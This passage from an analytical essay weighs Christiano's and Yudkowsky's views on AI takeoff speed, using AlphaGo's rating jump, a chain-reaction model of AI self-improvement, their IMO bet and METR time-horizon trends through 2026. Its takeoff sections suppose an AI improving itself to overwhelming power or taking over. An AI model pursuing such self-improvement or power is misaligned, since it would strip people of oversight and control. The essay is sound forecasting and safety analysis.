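The AlphaGo series illustrates this problem. If a bigger team gives a one-time boost, as in the formula at the start of this section, AlphaGo Fan should have received the boost in 2015, and a team of about the same size should then have returned to the old rate of 200 points a year. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors and the AlphaGo Zero paper has 17, so the team doesn't seem to have grown much. At the old rate, AlphaGo should have gained 400 points in the next two years, but it gained 2,041.

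A bigger team might instead speed up progress for as long as it keeps working. From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, the rating rose by about 1,020 points a year, five times the old rate. DeepMind's team was perhaps ten times larger than those of its rivals, so a fivefold speedup looks quite reasonable. One could also keep the one-time boost and add a term for training compute, which increased greatly over the same two years.

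The first version misses by more than 1,600 points, or eight years of progress at the old rate, while the other two can fit the data comfortably. Christiano was therefore too optimistic in expecting most reasonable assumptions to be roughly right. A forecaster could not have worked out which version to use from what was known about Go before 2015.

Some of the idea existed in advance. Brundage published his general proposal before he knew about AlphaGo, but it gave no numbers for Go. He also cites Alex Champandard, who recalled that game-AI experts meeting about a year earlier generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress in Go. They were right about the direction, but they don't seem to have said how large the speedup would be, and Brundage recorded Champandard's recollection after the event.

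Christiano did suggest measures that would be harder to adjust afterwards. One is how quickly results improve with fixed resources, and the other is how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls. He predicted that Go in the AlphaGo years would look "completely fine" on such measures. Nobody has a full series of this kind for Go, and the available results aren't especially smooth. They include a gain of 1,400 points from two networks on one machine and a 50-fold reduction in computing power from KataGo. DeepMind and Wu each found large improvements quickly once they tried, which fits Christiano's belief that neglected problems are easy to improve and Yudkowsky's belief in sudden gains from better designs equally well.

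Yudkowsky and Christiano largely agree that AlphaGo came from a well-funded group at DeepMind that made known techniques work together. Yudkowsky saw little new technology in AlphaGo, and said that no other team of about 15 people with a corporation's TPUs was trying to build anything like it. In the Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky transcript, Christiano told him that even the AlphaGo prototype had involved much more engineering than any earlier attempt at Go.

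Effort and method also depended on each other, so the credit can't be divided cleanly between them. Without its networks, AlphaGo was rated 1,457 and made little use of its GPUs. With the networks, it was rated 2,181 on one GPU and 2,890 on eight, so the last 700 points required both the networks and the hardware. Brundage noted that the same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman program 10 or 20 years earlier, and that a project starting 10 or 20 years later might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap. In his account, how big the jump looked depended largely on when somebody tried the method.

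It would help most to know how long small teams would have taken to match AlphaGo Fan without DeepMind. They already had policy networks and were gaining several ranks within months, which suggests that AlphaGo Fan was not many years ahead of them. But DeepMind published its design in January 2016, and everyone who wrote a strong Go program after that could read it, so we can't infer the answer from later programs.

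## What each reading implies for AI takeoff

If AlphaGo was a jump, AI as a whole might jump in the same way. Christiano thinks this is unlikely, because Go was a small, neglected field and AI will be an enormous one by the time it can transform the world. Yudkowsky thinks investment in a field does much less to prevent jumps than Christiano believes.

### The argument from investment

Christiano's argument runs roughly as follows:

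1. Large jumps happen mostly in fields where people have invested little.
2. AI that is close to transforming the world will attract enormous investment.
3. So the last steps before such AI should be fairly small, and weaker systems will already have changed the economy.

A well-funded newcomer to a neglected field can make several years' worth of improvements at once, because many easy ones are still available. Somebody has usually made them already in a crowded field. Christiano expects individual AI projects to keep finding big improvements, but he doesn't expect this of the projects that already hold the record.

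The second premise depends on profit. Suppose a company could raise X dollars to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have justified spending X/2 on an AI that would merely transform the world, because the profits in between would be huge. In 2021 he estimated annual spending at about $10 billion on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to reach something like trillions. He said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if total spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

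Christiano also argues that new methods usually start out worse than the old ones but improve faster. In an important field, he expects investors to notice this and invest heavily before the new method takes the lead, so a forecaster can plot the progress of both methods and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. In a small field, hardly anyone pays attention until the new method breaks the record.

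On this view, AlphaGo is the kind of jump one should expect in a field like Go. It would take a similar jump in a large industry to seriously weaken Christiano's position.

### Could the decisive system come from a neglected corner?

Yudkowsky replied that the world could spend trillions on AI and still neglect the approach that matters. Companies were already investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but almost none of that money went into Go. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with all spending on vehicles, and the first nuclear reactor was a small part of military research. One group might therefore spend $1 billion on the decisive approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

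He also doubted that the profits would be large enough to attract so much investment. He expected regulation to keep AI out of much of the economy, including construction and medicine, until it was powerful enough to get around governments.

Christiano answered by distinguishing innovation from industry. An innovation such as the Wright brothers' airplane can appear suddenly because few people are working on it, but it is usually not very useful at first. Aviation became important only after many people had improved the airplane, and by then it was an industry with more predictable progress. He considered deep learning a typical industry because individual discoveries were having less and less effect compared with training larger models.

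Christiano treated the atomic bomb as the most extreme precedent, but even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars. By his rough figures, the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and the project used a couple of percent of total munitions spending. Yudkowsky replied that he expects AI to be different from earlier technologies, because a prototype that could improve itself wouldn't have to wait for an industry to grow up around it.

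A weakness of Christiano's argument is that "field" has no natural boundary. A fair number of people were working on flight in 1903 if the field includes balloons and airships, but very few if it includes only heavier-than-air machines. After any jump, somebody can draw the boundary tightly around the new method and conclude that it was neglected.

Christiano partly solved this by naming a scale in advance. He predicted that whatever leads to transformative AI will have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021. He would be surprised if an obscure method suddenly took over a task people care about a lot, however broadly one defines it.

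In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether EfficientZero was a counterexample to Christiano's view. The program learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play, and may have needed about a quarter as much data as the best version of its predecessor, MuZero. Yudkowsky initially thought that this, if true, refuted Christiano's view. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold improvements, so he didn't find another fourfold improvement shocking. He also considered the benchmark at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI.

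Yudkowsky complained that whenever he proposed a test, Christiano replied that the present was too unlike the future Christiano was predicting. The complaint is reasonable, because a theory about heavily funded AI was hard to refute in 2021, when even the language model industry was small compared with the industries Christiano had in mind.

### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Yudkowsky also rejects the inference that steady investment produces steady results. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have far less than 95% of the ability of one with all 20. AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology, yet no earlier program had most of its strength. Similarly, he points out that no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled 10% as many transactions.

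Yudkowsky's favorite example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of human intelligence but less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Scott Alexander converts this to AI's timescale in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. About 7 million of the last 500 million years of evolution separate chimps from humans, and the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year.

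Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for their ability to do science or build technology, so it could leave a simple and very useful change undiscovered for a long time. AI companies want useful systems and will look for such changes directly. Alexander found this convincing enough to give the chimp comparison little weight. Yudkowsky maintained that the comparison still shows a fairly small change in design can produce much wider abilities. I think both points can be right, but we can't infer from the existence of such a change whether a crowded industry would find it early, while the rest of the system was still weak.

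Christiano expects that if one AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier one would have started the takeoff. His prediction is about what earlier systems could do, and he said he had no strong view about how much of the final technology they would contain.

### A threshold for self-improvement

Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement could have a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction. In the simplest model, each neutron causes k neutrons in the next generation, so one neutron becomes kⁿ after n generations. A tiny change in k near 1 can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. After 10,000 generations, k = 0.999 gives about 0.00005 neutrons and k = 1.001 gives about 22,000.

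For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. An AI just below the threshold would stop improving after a few changes to itself, while a slightly better one could continue.

Christiano replied that human researchers already keep the process going. He expected AI to help them a little at first, then more, and to overtake them when it contributes to progress about as fast as they do. Alexander had a similar doubt about the analogy. He couldn't find anything in AI research that corresponds to neutrons being lost, and he understood Christiano to mean that the feedback loop had already begun with tools like Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. He wanted positive evidence that progress would jump suddenly.

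A smooth process can still be very fast. Christiano described a case in which AI output doubles every year until AI takes over its own development. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The total time for all the later doublings is

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

This was close to the fastest takeoff he found plausible, and the world would have about a year once AI took over the research.

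Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most clearly when Christiano suggested measuring how long each AI would need to reach overwhelming power by improving itself. He guessed that this time might halve every year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings. At that rate, an AI that needed two years would exist about 13 years before one that needed two hours, and its takeoff would finish long before the faster system was possible.

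For the two-hour system to win this race, the 13 halvings would have to happen in less than two years, or about one every eight weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years earlier.

### How little AlphaGo settles

Ajeya Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano might not be very far apart on the technology. Yudkowsky had said that AI could go from below to above human ability in two hours if it was already in runaway self-improvement, or in a couple of years if the process was more like scaling up AlphaGo. Cotra pointed out that a couple of years was basically what Christiano expected. Christiano granted that if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at its games, the process would be extremely fast.

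DeepMind took two years to get from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, with people redesigning the program along the way. But AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after only 36 hours of training. Training that fast required a game that a computer can simulate perfectly and that always produces a clear winner. AI research often requires slow, expensive experiments, and it's much harder to tell which result is better. The Go record doesn't show how much an AI doing the research could reduce those delays.

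The two views also didn't make very different predictions about AlphaGo in advance. Yudkowsky hadn't predicted it, and Christiano's view allowed for it. Christiano wasn't certain of a slow takeoff. He gave about a 30% chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years, and 10 to 20% to something like Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario. AlphaGo can't change those probabilities much, because both views allowed for it.

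How sudden the progress looks also depends on what someone wants from a Go program. At least for training, programs had an intermediate stage of several years. In a later online discussion of an essay by Yudkowsky's institute, one participant disputed the idea that programs had gone instantly from useless training partners to opponents far beyond any human. The participant said that people were already training with Zen when it was a 5-dan amateur, and that by 2014 it was probably useful even to players preparing for professional certification. The same person thought that a real economic incentive would have produced strong programs earlier and made progress more gradual.

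### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano was frustrated that Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo as a surprise for gradualists without saying what he expected next. Both men could find historical precedents, so they couldn't settle the matter by appealing to history. Christiano emphasized computers, ships and other technologies that improved gradually, and thought sudden jumps in important industries were rare. The evidence for his view from AI Impacts' case studies is mixed. They include many large jumps, but they measure performance rather than economic impact.

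Christiano asked for predictions in advance. This was difficult because Yudkowsky expects fairly ordinary progress until shortly before a catastrophe, which leaves few earlier events to bet on. He did name some events he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and $10 trillion of spending on training a single model.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school contest with six hard problems. Christiano first gave AI less than a 4% chance of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, then raised this to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance.

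Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms. An AI built before the contest had to be capable of gold under exam conditions in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. He separately gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem. They played for credibility, which he measured in bits:

- If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

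Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google both announced experimental language models that had solved five of the six problems, all but the hardest, which was just enough for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Alexander Wei, who said that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

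Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That changes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, which implies he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely in a world headed for a hard takeoff as in one that wasn't. But he also wrote that the result would say little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had received little investment, had little economic importance, and had almost no trend to extrapolate.

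The 2025 IMO results don't look much like a jump. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* notes that Google's specialized system AlphaProof had already solved four of six problems in 2024. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The new models solved the five problems rated 5 to 25 and missed the one rated 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in May 2025.

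Epoch AI concluded that the medal mainly showed better reliability. The medal also depended partly on luck, because only one other Olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. Yudkowsky was right to expect faster progress in mathematics than Christiano did, but the bet tested speed much more than suddenness. Christiano's planned update on hard takeoff therefore looks too large in hindsight.

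### Steep or broken progress in 2025 and 2026

AI is no longer a neglected field, so a break from trend as large as AlphaGo's in mainstream AI research would now be real evidence against Christiano's view.

The best data series for looking for a discontinuity comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set.

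*METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives METR's older estimate, a doubling every seven months. The next table starts with a one-hour time horizon in March 2025 and applies both rates for 20 months.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 7 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 47 hours |
| Observed, on the new tasks | – | up to 27 hours |

Progress was clearly faster than the old trend. Going from 1 hour to 27 requires about 4.75 doublings, which would have taken 33 months at the old rate but took 20. By AI Impacts' formula, that is about 1.1 years ahead of trend. AlphaGo gained about eight years on its trend over a similar period. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but only an enormous error could account for the difference between 1.1 years and eight.

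The change in speed was smaller too. The time horizon now grows about twice as fast as before, while Go ratings rose about five times as fast in the AlphaGo years. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow again once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The speedup looks more like a change in slope than a discontinuity, and so far it fits Christiano's view of crowded fields fairly well.

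The absence of a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition isn't very reassuring, though. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a model would have to multiply it by about 145,000 to land ten years ahead of the trend. Starting from one hour, that means tasks that would take one person about 70 years of full-time work. On such a steep trend, AI could become dangerous without ever producing a discontinuity.

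Many forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. When Christiano and Yudkowsky were working out their bet in late 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, under rules that also required its developers to publish the system. The median forecast was 2039. These forecasters were surprised, as were the experts who thought Go was a decade away, but surprise alone doesn't show that progress departed from its earlier trend.

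A benchmark score can also be a poor measure of the size of an advance. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale on which one extra point always means the same gain in ability, so a small rise in score could be a large advance, or the reverse. Yudkowsky made a similar objection in 2021, when he asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be. METR's time horizon has a familiar unit, but it doesn't show whether the step from 27 hours to 54 matters more than the step from one hour to two.

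The most useful measure for the argument about thresholds would be how well AI can make further progress in AI without human help. Christiano suggested this measure to Yudkowsky a week after that objection, and expected it to improve continuously. Software tasks are an important part of that work, but AI could improve smoothly on them and still lack an ability it needs to do without human researchers. If an AI acquired that ability, research could speed up sharply even though the time horizon had barely changed.
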